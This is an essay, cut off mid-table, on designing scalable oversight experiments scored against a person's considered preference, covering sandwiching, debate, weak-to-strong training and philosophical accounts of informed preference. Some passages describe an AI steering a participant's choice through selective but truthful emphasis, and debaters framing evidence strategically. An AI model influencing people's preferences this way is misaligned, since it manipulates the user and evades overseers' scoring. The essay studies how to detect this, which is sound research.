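# Designing oversight experiments whose ground truth is a person's considered preference

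## What oversight experiments score, and what changes when the answer is a preference

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that is better at a task than the people supervising it. The usual ways of training language models depend on someone judging the output. People compare two answers, and training makes the model produce more of the kind they prefer. When they can't tell a good answer from a bad one, training rewards whatever looks good to them. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define scalable oversight as the ability to keep supplying reliable labels, reward signals or critiques after models reach broadly human-level performance. Researchers have proposed *oversight methods*, procedures meant to let a weaker *overseer* (whoever judges or labels the output) get good results from a stronger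 system, and they run experiments to test whether these methods work.

An oversight experiment needs a *ground truth*, an answer to score the result against, and this is nearly always a fact the experimenters already know. But much of what people ask of a capable AI has no answer key. Which job to take or where to spend a free weekend depends on the person's *considered preference*, which is what they would choose under stated better conditions, such as more information, time, discussion or experience.

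### Where the known answer comes from

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). The model sits between two groups, non-experts who cannot do the task reliably and experts who can. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then grade the result. In the standard illustration, people with no medical training try to get sound health advice from a language model, and clinicians assess it. The known answer is the experts' evaluation or, in simpler versions, a dataset's answer key. Cotra herself was interested in "fuzzy" tasks, which have no adequate automatic training signal.

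In debate, two AI systems of equal ability argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Supporters hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, so that a judge who could not have found the answer alone can still recognise it after hearing both sides. Experimenters usually take questions from a labelled dataset and assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one.

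In weak-to-strong training, a small model supervises instead of a person. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had a small model (the teacher) label examples, trained a large model (the student) on those labels, and tested whether the student would outperform the teacher. They used ground-truth labels to train the teacher, to train a second copy of the large model that marks the ceiling, and to score all three models on the final test. The result is the share of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling that the student closes. On language benchmarks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level teacher typically closed about half of the gap, and nearly 80 percent with an extra training term that rewarded confident predictions. Results were much poorer on the task nearest to preferences, predicting which ChatGPT replies human raters would favour, and even there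 the raters' recorded choices served as the ground truth. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) presents the same three steps, including the ground-truth labels, as the pipeline that later work adopted.

### A factual experiment in detail

Bowman and colleagues ran an early sandwiching experiment that shows how useful a fixed answer is. They hired ten people as overseers through a data-labelling company, five for each of two tasks. One task was MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other was QuALITY, reading-comprehension questions on stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The overseers got five minutes, so they had to rely on the AI, a chat model with 52 billion parameters that often made mistakes. They could question it however they liked before choosing an answer. Each person answered 100 questions with the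 model and a different 100 without it, and each dataset's answer key replaced the expert graders.

| Accuracy (percent) | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Expert estimate | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model scored higher than either the model alone or the people alone. The analysis covers eight of the ten participants, because one person on each task did too well unaided (84 percent on MMLU, 89 percent on QuALITY) to count as the weak party. The experimenters also revealed the right answer after every question, which no one could do in a real case of oversight. The overseers became overconfident: on the MMLU questions where the group vote had the maximum confidence of 99 percent, it was right 81 percent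 of the time.

The fixed answers also let other researchers re-examine the result. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that on MMLU, assisted overseers were less likely to be right when they went beyond a single turn of conversation. Part of the gain could come from overseers answering for themselves when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't, which would raise the score without making them better at catching the model's errors.

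Four years on, factual scoring is still the norm. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people across five experiments to judge claims about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life, that few lay people know well. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, followed an exchange in which Claude Opus 4.5 did the arguing, and chose again. Among people who read a debate on the claim in question, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Among those who heard a single AI adviser argue for one assigned answer, it slipped from 51.3 to 48.8. (The debate group started below the 50 percent that guessing would give, so some of its rise may be a return from an unlucky start.)

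Carro and colleagues kept to verifiable claims because the subjects on which people hold strong views, especially politics, often lack an objective answer. A debate on a subjective question might change people's opinions, but that would not show that their judgment had improved. The one exception they know of among debate experiments is *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), which used subjective questions and measured persuasiveness instead. Other debate work from 2026 also used questions with verifiable answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used mathematics problems, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming and logic puzzles because their correctness is easiest to measure.

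### Nine requirements for a debate task

The reasoning behind this habit goes back to Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. AI systems of the time could not hold a natural-language debate, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people played the debaters as well as the judge. They listed what a good task for such an experiment needs:

1. The experimenters know the true answer from some source other than the debate.
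2. False answers are plausible, and the judge does not know the right one at the start.
3. The debaters know more than the judge. Otherwise one could simply ask the judge.
4. A complete argument for the answer is too long to fit in the debate, so that the two sides have to find the point on which they really disagree.
5. The judge can check some facts, by recognising them or looking them up.
6. Nothing like tone of voice or hesitation gives the liar away, since an AI would have no such "tells".
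7. There are enough questions, judges and debaters for statistically meaningful results.
8. Optionally, the task touches a known bias, so that the experiment can show whether debate reduces or amplifies it.
9. Ideally, the task is realistic and resembles the questions people will put to AI, ethical ones included.

Irving and Askell acknowledge that there may be no single experiment that meets all nine criteria. The first, that experimenters know the right answer, conflicts with what they want debate for. Their goal is AI that does what people want, and by human values they mean roughly whatever leads people to choose one option over another, after correction by reflection. On that view, the right answer to a value-laden question is the one the person would give if they had their biases pointed out, all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think. Nobody has that answer, so experimenters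 cannot tell whether a debate reached it. If they did have it, they could train a model on it directly and would not need debate.

They advised starting in simple, verifiable domains, where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not, and working up toward questions of value, where they expected measurement to get harder. They also sketched an intermediate case, based on a well-known field experiment in which employers responded differently to otherwise identical résumés depending on whether the name sounded White or African American. Suppose judges decide, after hearing a debate, whether to call an applicant back. The experimenters don't know which applicants deserve a call, but most people would agree that the name should make no difference, so the experimenters can still score that part of the judging by checking whether debate shrinks the name's effect.

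### Does success on facts carry over?

The case for testing preferences directly starts from the fact that an argument can change the correct answer when that answer is a preference. For example, an argument about where to spend a weekend can change where the listener wants to go. A debater can mislead a judge about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, but the correct answer stays the same, so experimenters can count the judge's error.

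Factual scoring can miss this kind of steering. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debate can contain only accurate reports and reach the correct verdict, yet still leave the judge with an interpretation of the evidence that a debater chose for strategic reasons. Such a debate gets full marks on a factual question, but when someone is deciding what they want, how they interpret the evidence is a large part of the decision.

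The field's stated purpose also points toward preferences. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, complain that current training follows a supervisor's immediate, superficial wishes when it should follow her "extrapolated volition", roughly what she would want on reflection. But their benchmark compares the rewards an AI earns for arguing the true and false answers, so someone must know the true answer. They acknowledge that methods that do well on it may work only where a ground truth exists. Kenton and colleagues list value judgments and trade-offs among the tasks where debate is most needed, but test it on mathematics. Bowman's overseers noted that their model was more useful on factual questions than on questions of interpretation, where it tended to invent things, though this is only a weak hint because the model dates from 2022.

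Still, questions with one right answer are very useful because they make results easier to check. Recchia and colleagues could critique an earlier result in detail because all 200 of its questions had one right answer. If the questions had been about what each overseer wanted, it would have been hard to tell whether overseers had questioned the model well or simply deferred to it. Many preferences also depend on facts. Irving and Askell illustrate debate with an AI assistant that helps someone choose between Alaska and Bali for a holiday, and the debate depends on whether a passport will arrive in time and on the fact that it is January. A method that cannot help the judge get such facts right will serve her badly, whatever climate she prefers.

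These arguments are more compatible than they might seem. A method that fails on facts is unlikely to do well on preferences that depend on them, so factual tests are an easy first screen. But passing them is little evidence that a method can handle the part of a decision that the facts don't settle, so experimenters have to score preferences to test that part.

One way to keep an answer key is to tell the person what to want. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, had a language model write requirements documents based on real websites, and treated each document as the user's true intent. Users, most of them simulated, then answered an AI's multiple-choice questions with that intent in mind. The score was the share of the listed requirements that the AI's finished document met. With Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the AI's document, the score rose from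 0.36 under ordinary chat to 0.55 under the structured questions. A goal that experimenters give the user is an *assigned preference*. Experiments with assigned preferences can test whether a method conveys a fixed goal to the AI, but not what happens when the user is undecided or when the questions change what she wants.

### Two trips and four measurement problems

In a smaller version of the Alaska-or-Bali case, a *participant* can have one of two prepaid weekend trips, to the coast or to the mountains. The participant is the person whose preference the experiment is about, and she also acts as overseer. An AI knows far more than she does about both trips, including the train connections, the likely weather, and what earlier guests complained about. Her *quick judgment*, given with no help and no time to think, is the coast. After half an hour with the AI, she says the mountains. The experimenters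 have to decide whether the oversight method served her well.

Experiments that score answers against a participant's considered preference have no independent check. The answer they record as her preference, the *reference judgment*, comes from her own reports or from other people's view of what she should choose. The trip she wants has no equivalent of an exam key, which exists whether or not the overseer ever sees it. A commenter on Cotra's essay compared this to a business owner who knows roughly what she wants from a contract and a lawyer who knows the law but not her wishes. The expert grader would have to be the same business owner with legal training added, and for most decisions no such person is available.

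Her answers may also be *unstable*. She may say mountains on Tuesday and coast on Friday, even if the wording and the facts are the same. If she switched answers on an exam question, one of them would be wrong, and the answer key would show which. With a preference, she may barely care which trip she gets, or she may have been tired on Friday. If the method's result disagrees with Friday's record, some of the disagreement is due to the record rather than the method.

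The *method can also influence the answer*. Suppose the AI truthfully describes the mountain views at length and mentions the coast only in passing. She picks the mountains, and when the experimenters ask later, she still says mountains. The method gets a perfect score against a preference it helped create. Forbidding the AI from changing her mind wouldn't fix this, because the AI might also have told her that the coastal hotel sits above a nightclub, and changing her mind for that reason is the help she came for. The experiment has to distinguish informing her from pushing her, and it can't do that from her final choice alone, because she picks the mountains in both cases.

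Last, *"considered" has several defensible meanings*. She might choose the coast after reading everything about both places, the mountains after a week's thought, and the coast again after talking it over with the friend who is coming along. This differs from instability, because each answer could be steady, honest and free of pressure. More reading, time and discussion should all bring a careful person closer to the same answer to a factual question, but they may lead her to different choices of trip. A method can therefore score well against one version of her considered preference and badly against another.

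## Deciding which judgment counts as the person's considered preference

Before collecting any data, experimenters should choose which version of the participant's considered preference they will score against. Suppose the AI has steered the participant toward the mountains, and the experimenters already know that she picked the coast after two hours of reading and the mountains after a week. They could then make the oversight method look good or bad by choosing which of her two choices to score against.

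A *target specification* is a one-page statement of whose judgment counts and under what conditions. It has seven entries: the person, the pair of options, the information she gets, the time she has, the people she may talk to, her experience of the options, and the date on which she answers. Here are three ways to fill it in for the weekend trips. In each, the participant may also answer that she has no preference.

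| | After reading | After a week | After both trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | The participant | The participant | The participant |
| Options | Coast or mountains, both prepaid | Same | Same |
| Information | A file on trains, weather and guest complaints, equally long for each trip | The two booking pages | Whatever she noticed while there |
| Time | Two hours | Seven days | One evening |
| Discussion | None | None | The friend who came along |
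| Experience | Neither trip | Neither trip | Both trips |
| Date of judgment | Same afternoon | A week later | The day after the second trip |
| Possible answer | Coast | Mountains | No preference |

A careful researcher could defend any of these columns. The file might tip her toward the coast because the train is direct. Over a week she might notice that she keeps picturing an empty mountain path. Having taken both trips, she might think one was as good as the other. (The last column costs the most, since somebody has to pay for two weekends. It also changes the question slightly, because by then she can only say which trip she would take again.)

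### What a fully informed person would want

Philosophers writing about well-being have given the most detailed descriptions of what "considered" could mean. They start from the fact that people can want things that turn out badly for them. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Full-information accounts deal with such cases by defining a person's good as what she would want if she knew enough. Richard Brandt's 1979 version counts only the desires that would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly.

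Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how the requirements for a person's judgment to count as fully informed grow. She needs full information about the option and its consequences, and arguably about the alternatives too. She must also be able to understand that information. She can't learn from facts about two films how each would affect her, so she must have experienced them as well. Finally, she must be good at choosing means to her ends. A person who met all these requirements would have lived every life open to her and understood it all, and her wishes might have little to do with the original person's good. In Shemmer's example, an uneducated labourer's informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems. Peter Railton's 1986 version avoids this problem by asking what the informed self would want the actual self to want.

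Railton's change affects the first entry in the specification. In a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author point out that someone going to the cinema has good reason to look up the showing times, but a fully informed version of her already knows them and so doesn't want to. Similarly, a participant who has just read a long file on the mountains may no longer care about the guided walk that would have helped her that morning. The experimenters must therefore choose between asking "Which trip do you want now?" and "Which trip do you want for yourself as you were before you read this?" The second is closer to Railton's view, but Shemmer notes that the informed self then needs some standard for adjusting her own tastes to someone else's. A wine expert might advise her untrained self against an expensive bottle because that self wouldn't enjoy it enough, but this reason relies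 on an idea of what is good for her, which the theory was supposed to supply.

An experiment cannot implement a full-information account literally, because the person would have to know everything and have experienced every life available to her, so any real study has to use a reduced version. Fumagalli (2025) defends one in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. It relies on *informed* preferences, which people form from accurate information and considered judgment, and rejects *ideal* preferences, which would require complete information and unlimited cognitive ability. How much information someone needs can vary with the person and the choice. Experimenters can use this version, but they still have to decide how much information is enough.

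Sobel's paper suggests a way to decide which judgment counts as a person's considered preference. Sobel is answering David Enoch, who asked why anyone who thinks a person's desires settle what is good for her should want to improve those desires first. We put fresh batteries in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, fresh batteries would be pointless. Sobel replies that better information makes the person's desire a desire for the option as it really is. If she wants a trip to the coast because she imagines a quiet hotel, and the hotel is above a nightclub, then in a sense she doesn't want that trip. Sobel compares this with a careful ice-cream tasting, where the organisers clear each taster's palate, make sure everyone is equally hungry and vary the order of the flavours. They can do all of this without knowing which flavour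 will win.

Experimenters can copy this procedure almost directly. They include in the file whatever makes her picture of either trip more accurate, take equal care over both trips, vary which one she reads about first, and have someone who doesn't know what the AI recommended prepare the file. This gives them a reason for each condition that does not depend on the answer they hope to get, though it does not settle how long the file should be or whether she should wait a week.

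### The objections of Sobel and Rosati

Sobel's 1994 objections to full-information accounts still matter for experiments. One is that some experiences rule out others. For example, nobody can compare all their possible first kisses from experience, because they can have only one. The third column of the table has a mild form of this problem. The participant takes the second trip just after returning from the first, perhaps tired of trains, so experimenters would have to vary the order across participants.

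According to crazy88's post, Sobel also considered giving the ideal judge amnesia between lives and restoring all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like living it, and the procedure might drive the judge mad. Another objection is that a person's informed self at thirty and her informed self at fifty may give different advice, with no obvious reason to prefer either. In response, the post suggests letting several informed versions of a person vote and trade as if in a parliament. In an experiment, that would mean collecting judgments on several dates and combining them using weights that somebody would have to choose.

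Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that a person's fully informed self may lack authority over her, because she may not care what that self would want. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, gives the example of someone who hates chocolate. She has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to. Rosati's second objection is that the ideal judge may be impossible. To appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity, a judge would need a personality so changeable that nothing in it could favour either life. Norlin replies that Rosati shows this to be puzzling rather than impossible, and that neither objection applies to accounts on which people know only as much as they are capable of knowing.

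These objections have more force when the options would change the person more. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream leaves her tastes as they were, and choosing a weekend away is much closer to that than to choosing between two characters. So the cut-down version is still usable for small decisions. Rosati's worry about authority also suggests a simple check. Norlin treats it as an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their ideal adviser wanted for them. Before the study starts, experimenters can show the participant the specification and ask whether she would accept a choice she made under those conditions as a better guide than her quick judgment. If she wouldn't, they have little basis for calling the result her considered preference.

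### Reflective equilibrium as a procedure

John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), relies less on information and more on making a person's views fit together. The person starts with her judgments about particular cases, looks for principles that would explain them, and revises whichever she is less sure of until the two agree. Rawls developed the method for questions of justice, but it adapts easily to choosing a weekend trip. The participant lists what she wants from the trip, most important first. If she ranked rest first but picked the trip with five-hour hikes, she can revise the list or choose a different trip.

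Only some judgments are suitable starting points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry gives Rawls's three conditions: the person should be able to reach the right decision (reasonably well informed, for instance), in a fit state to do so (not frightened or upset), and motivated to get it right, which would exclude someone who stands to gain or lose from the result. Experimenters can include the first two in a specification unchanged. The third needs changing because the participant is the one who will go on the trip, and the experimenters want her to care how it turns out. They should instead remove any outside reason to favour one answer, such as a bonus for agreeing with the AI.

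The procedure also needs a stopping rule. Rawls does not assume that anyone reaches a final equilibrium, or that there is only one. Experimenters could stop when both the list and the choice stay the same for two rounds in a row, or after ninety minutes. A participant who began with a different list might reach a different equilibrium, and the method gives no reason to call that a mistake.

Researchers on AI oversight sometimes use "reflective equilibrium" in a different sense from Rawls's. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* uses it for the fully informed, unhurried answer that debate is supposed to approximate, which is closer to Railton's view than to Rawls's back-and-forth between cases and principles. Irving and Askell doubt that this answer is well defined for real people, whose moral judgments come from a messy combination of brain processes in which reasoning plays a limited part.

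### Is there an answer before anyone asks?

All of these accounts seem to assume that a good enough procedure would reveal a preference the person already has, at least in outline. Many psychologists doubt this. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Paul Slovic reviews more than two decades of evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering questions about them.

The best-known evidence comes from gambles. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one of their studies on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, using pairs of bets like this one:

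- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24;
- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Players chose between a safer bet and a long shot, each worth nine chips on average. They chose the two about equally often, but when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88 percent of the time. Even among players who had chosen the safer bet, 87 percent put a higher price on the long shot. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding and listed 13 possible flaws, but the reversals persisted. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman later found that only 10 percent of the reversals came from circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The rest arose because choosing and pricing gave different answers. Mostly, people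 overpriced the long shot, because they focus more on sums of money when they state a price.

The effect also appears outside gambling. In a study by Julie Irwin, Slovic and colleagues, 41 percent of participants chose cleaner air over a computer upgrade but put a higher price on the upgrade. Slovic's explanation is that people look for reasons when they choose, and the reasons for clean air are nobler. So the specification needs an eighth entry for the form of the question. If experimenters ask the participant to pick a trip, she may choose the one that is easier to justify, but if they ask how much money she would accept to give up each trip, she may give more weight to what each one cost. The exercise with the written list could have a similar bias toward options that are easy to justify in writing.

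Slovic opens with an old joke, borrowed from Tversky and Richard Thaler, about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. The difference determines what kind of error is possible in an oversight experiment. If there is already a fact about which trip a person would choose on reflection, as there is about her body temperature, then a reference judgment is a measurement that can be wrong, and the oversight method may be right when the record is wrong. If two specifications of the reference judgment disagree, at least one of them measures her preference badly. But if she constructs the preference as she answers, there is no earlier preference for the judgment to get wrong. Two specifications that disagree have then produced two preferences, and a score shows how well the method matched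 one of them.

Some evidence favours the view that preferences are more stable. Slovic reports that two teams eliminated preference reversals in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Perhaps practice helped the players discover preferences they already had, or perhaps they learned to be consistent to avoid the penalties. Either way, people rarely get that kind of practice with the decisions they bring to an AI adviser. Slovic expects people to construct their preferences mainly when the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgery.

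Experimenters do not have to settle whether people already have a preference or construct one when asked. Even if a participant constructs hers on the spot, there can be a fact about what she would say under a fixed procedure, or at least about how likely each answer is. A score against that fact can still be wrong, for example because she skipped half the file. If Slovic is right that people construct preferences, the score cannot show that she held this one all along. It is therefore safest to name the procedure when reporting a result, as in "the method agreed with what participants chose after two hours with the file."

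Slovic judges a stated preference by the procedure that produced it, writing that "truth ultimately resides in the process, rather than in the outcome". On this view, people who design surveys of public values should work as architects, building a defensible expression of value, rather than as archaeologists uncovering one. An experimenter can accept this advice, but it makes her responsible for the design of the procedure.

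### When the choice changes the chooser

So far the participant has been more or less the same person before and after. But the philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices lead to experiences that teach a person something she could not have learned otherwise and also change what she cares about. Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. Beforehand, the prospective parent cannot know what it will be like for her, and afterwards she judges with preferences that the experience helped to form. Adding pages to the file won't help, because she can learn what it is like only by having the child.

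A weekend trip rarely changes what a person prefers, but it can. Suppose a woman would choose the coast over the mountains, but if she tried climbing in the mountains she would come home a climber, unable to imagine having gone anywhere else. If she had gone to the coast, she would have been content with that too. Experimenters then have to decide whether to count her preference from before the trip or after it. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that how good a life is for someone depends on how she feels about it while she is leading it, not on how she would have felt had she never led it. It also gives up the idea that her preference between two lives determines which is better for her. On this view, experimenters would compare how happy climbers are with climbing and how happy beach-goers are with the beach, instead of asking anyone to choose. Paul suggests that the person decide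 whether she wants to discover who she would become. A participant can answer that question in advance, but experimenters can't tell from her answer which trip she will be glad she took.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, have a more definite proposal: judge the whole course of events from where the person ends up. They describe an interaction with an AI as a sequence, called τ, that includes the state of the world, the person's beliefs and preferences, the AI's actions and the way it presents information. Her preferences at the end, time T, are θ_T. Their condition of reflective endorsement is

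*D*(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where *D* measures how dissatisfied she is with the sequence when she looks back on it, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will accept. *D* is high if she would prefer some change to what happened that was readily available at the time.

The climber passes easily, but so would someone whom the AI had talked into loving the mountains, because her final preferences are the ones the AI gave her. To guard against this, Kanwal and Tran add a limit on influence. They cap how far her expected preferences under the AI can differ from her expected preferences under a baseline, both in total and at any one step. The baseline might be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. They also require that the AI not make her factual beliefs less accurate on average. Measuring influence in an experiment is a separate problem with its own designs, but both require someone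 to choose the comparison.

The paper proposes a framework and reports no experiment. It clearly specifies whose preference counts (the person as she is at the end) and when (T), but leaves the rest open. Kanwal and Tran say that endorsement depends on the time of evaluation. The climber, for example, may be euphoric if T is the Sunday evening, but may have sold her boots by the following month. They say that one could instead require endorsement over a period, and that how to elicit it and which parts of the past to treat as changeable are value-laden choices.

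### Who chooses the conditions?

Experimenters can't look up what a participant really wants, but they can specify conditions and find out what she chooses under them. For example, they can record her choice after two hours with a particular file, and another team can repeat the procedure. Choosing those conditions requires a value judgment. Somebody has to decide that two hours of reading should count for more than a week of daydreaming, or that what a climber wants during the climb should override what she wanted when she booked the trip. Fumagalli quotes the economists Ben McQuillin and Robert Sugden, who call concepts such as "complete information" and "unlimited cognition" "inescapably normative".

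The conditions can also favour a particular method. Debate works by giving the participant facts and arguments, so it will probably do better against a standard based on reading than against one based on a week's thought or direct experience. A team could choose the reading standard for good reasons and still give debate an advantage.

The best reply is to preregister several specifications and report them all. Before collecting data, the team files a public document listing, say, the three columns of the table, the reason for including each, and how it will calculate the scores. Afterwards it publishes every score, including any that make the method look bad, so a reader who thinks hindsight matters most can look at that column. Each specification should have a serious defender, and the list should be short, because with twenty specifications a method would probably look good on a few by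 luck.

The team also has to say what happens when the specifications disagree. Fumagalli describes a strict rule from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, under which one option is better for a person only if she never chooses the other when both are available, whatever the conditions. If her choices vary, it is indeterminate which option is better, unless some of those choices rest on a demonstrable mistake about the options. Under this rule, a decision has a single right answer only if she gives the same answer under all three specifications. The participant in the table gives three different answers, so the decision about her weekend has no right answer. The experimenters could set aside one of those answers if she gave it only because she had misread the train timetable.

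A strict rule that counts only the decisions on which all three specifications agree may leave too few decisions. Bernheim concedes that the approach may not separate options well when inconsistent choices are common. In work on preferences that an AI can change, Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed accepting only AI policies that are at least as good as doing nothing by every preference the person might come to have. Kanwal and Tran make a similar criticism of this proposal, which they expect would often mean doing nothing. The strict rule therefore works better as an additional result than as the main score. The team can report the method's agreement with each specification separately, then its agreement on the decisions where all three gave the same answer, and the number of such decisions.

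When experimenters run several specifications on the same person, each judgment can affect the next. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preference was weak. A participant who picks the coast after reading may still pick it a week later partly because they chose it before. With enough people, experimenters can randomly assign each participant to one specification and compare the groups. They then learn how often the specifications give different answers across the group, but not which specification would have changed a particular participant's mind.

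## Choosing decisions where a first answer and a considered answer can differ

Suppose 100 participants choose between two trips, read the file for two hours and choose again, and 90 give the same answer both times. An oversight method that ignores the AI and returns each person's quick judgment will score 90 percent. An excellent method might score 95 percent, but its advantage would rest on five people. Experimenters therefore need decisions where people often change their answer after considering it, as well as a careful specification of the considered preference.

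### What makes a decision usable

A good decision meets five criteria:

1. Quick and considered answers differ for a fair share of participants.
2. The AI knows something relevant that the participant doesn't.
3. Both options are plausible, before and after she has thought about them.
4. She can check some of what the AI tells her.
5. She cares which option she gets.

Irving and Askell's list for debate tasks already includes the AI's extra knowledge, the plausible options and the checkable facts. The gap between the first answer and the considered answer is a new requirement. It limits how much the judge can improve in a preference experiment, just as the gap between the judge's unaided answers and the answer key does in a factual one.

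The decision should also matter to the participant. Someone who barely minds which of two trips she gets may answer differently every time, so a high rate of changed answers can come from indifference as well as reflection. Experimenters should therefore ask each participant how much she would mind getting the other option.

The options have to stay plausible after the participant has thought about them, or the decision turns into a factual question. If every participant picks the mountains after reading in the file that the coastal hotel sits above a nightclub, an AI can get full marks by recommending the mountains to everyone, without knowing anything about any particular person. The best pairs of options still divide people who are well informed.

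One way to build such pairs is to take a requirement someone has stated and offer an option that breaks it but makes up for it in another way. A traveller who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 may happily accept a lower rating if the meal costs less than half as much, though she probably couldn't have said so in advance. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, wrote software that adds such trade-offs to existing travel and shopping tasks. The software keeps a task only if some plan that breaks the original request is clearly better for the simulated customer than the best plan that satisfies it. The trade-off must also describe what she would accept better than simpler changes to the request, such as a higher budget. The software kept 88 of 102 travel tasks and 87 of 97 shopping tasks.

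Zhang and colleagues then asked 20 people to choose plans on behalf of a described traveller. In every case where the plan outside the request made up for its weakness with something the traveller cared about, a majority chose it. When it compensated with something the traveller didn't care about, most kept to the request. The researchers never used an AI agent's performance to select decisions. Oversight experimenters should follow the same rule, because a team that drops decisions after seeing its method fail on them can make any method look good.

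### Trips, purchases, reading and moral dilemmas

| | Weekend trip | Purchase | What to read | Moral dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers differ | Likely, if details hold surprises | Likely, if the buyer can't see key features | Likely, since titles say little | Seldom |
| AI knows more | Trains, weather, complaints | Specifications, prices, faults | The full text of both | Very little, because the story supplies the facts |
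| Both plausible | Yes, at equal cost | Only if there is a trade-off | Yes, on the same subject | Yes, by design |
| Checkable claims | Many | Nearly all | Contents, but not usefulness | Hardly any |
| Participant cares | If she will really go | If she will keep the item | If she needs it for her work | Rarely, in an invented case |

Trips meet all the criteria, but someone has to pay for them. Purchases offer the most facts to check, but those facts can settle the choice and leave no room for personal preference. If two televisions differ only in price and resolution, everyone who reads the specifications may pick the same one. Choosing between a quiet dishwasher and a larger one still depends on what the buyer values.

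Choices about what to read take little time to test. A participant can choose between two articles by their titles, read both in an hour, and say which one was more worth her time. She can check whether an article contains the proof or data the AI said it did, but only she can tell whether the article was useful.

People rarely change their answers to moral dilemmas, which limits the use of dilemmas here even though they take only a minute to read and have no answer key. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, asked people to choose between two options in a dilemma, showed them reasons for their choice, against it or both, and let them choose again. Most kept their first decision, and they rated the reasons that supported it more favourably than the reasons against it. Bago and De Neys (2018), in *The intuitive greater good*, had people answer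 under time pressure while holding a pattern in memory, then answer again with no time limit. Most of those who finally chose to sacrifice one person to save several had also chosen that in their first answer.

Other studies did find some effect of reflection. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, participants who thought about their reasons paid more attention to moral norms than those who relied on intuition. The review in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* describes mixed evidence on mental load. One study of 82 people found that a distracting task made utilitarian answers (aimed at the best total outcome) 0.75 seconds slower but no less common, while later studies found that it did make them less common. So reflection may shift a group's average answer somewhat, but an oversight experiment needs more than that because it scores each person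 against their own considered answer. The AI must also have something to contribute, and a dilemma about an imaginary runaway trolley already states every relevant fact. A real choice with a moral side, such as which of two charities should get $50 of the experimenters' money, would fit much better.

### The Oxford and Ought project on slow judgments

A team from the University of Oxford and Ought, an AI research organisation, tried to build a large dataset of quick and considered answers from the same people. They describe the attempt in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) and say the dataset has serious limitations.

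Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* starts from the observation that machine learning usually trains on quick reactions. A video site can count clicks and likes on a lecture, but a student would prefer recommendations based on the opinion of someone who had checked the lecture's sources. According to the paper, one such opinion could take five hours of research, so the team planned to collect many fast judgments and fewer slow ones, and to train models to predict the slow ones from the mixture.

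They settled on two tasks. In Fermi comparisons, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, without looking anything up. In the Politifact task, they judged whether a politician's or journalist's statement was true, and could search the web. Both tasks asked for a probability between 0 and 1, in three timed stages:

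| Additional time allowed | Fermi | Politifact |
|---|---|---|
| Fast judgment | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Medium judgment | 60 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Slow judgment | 180 seconds | 360 seconds |

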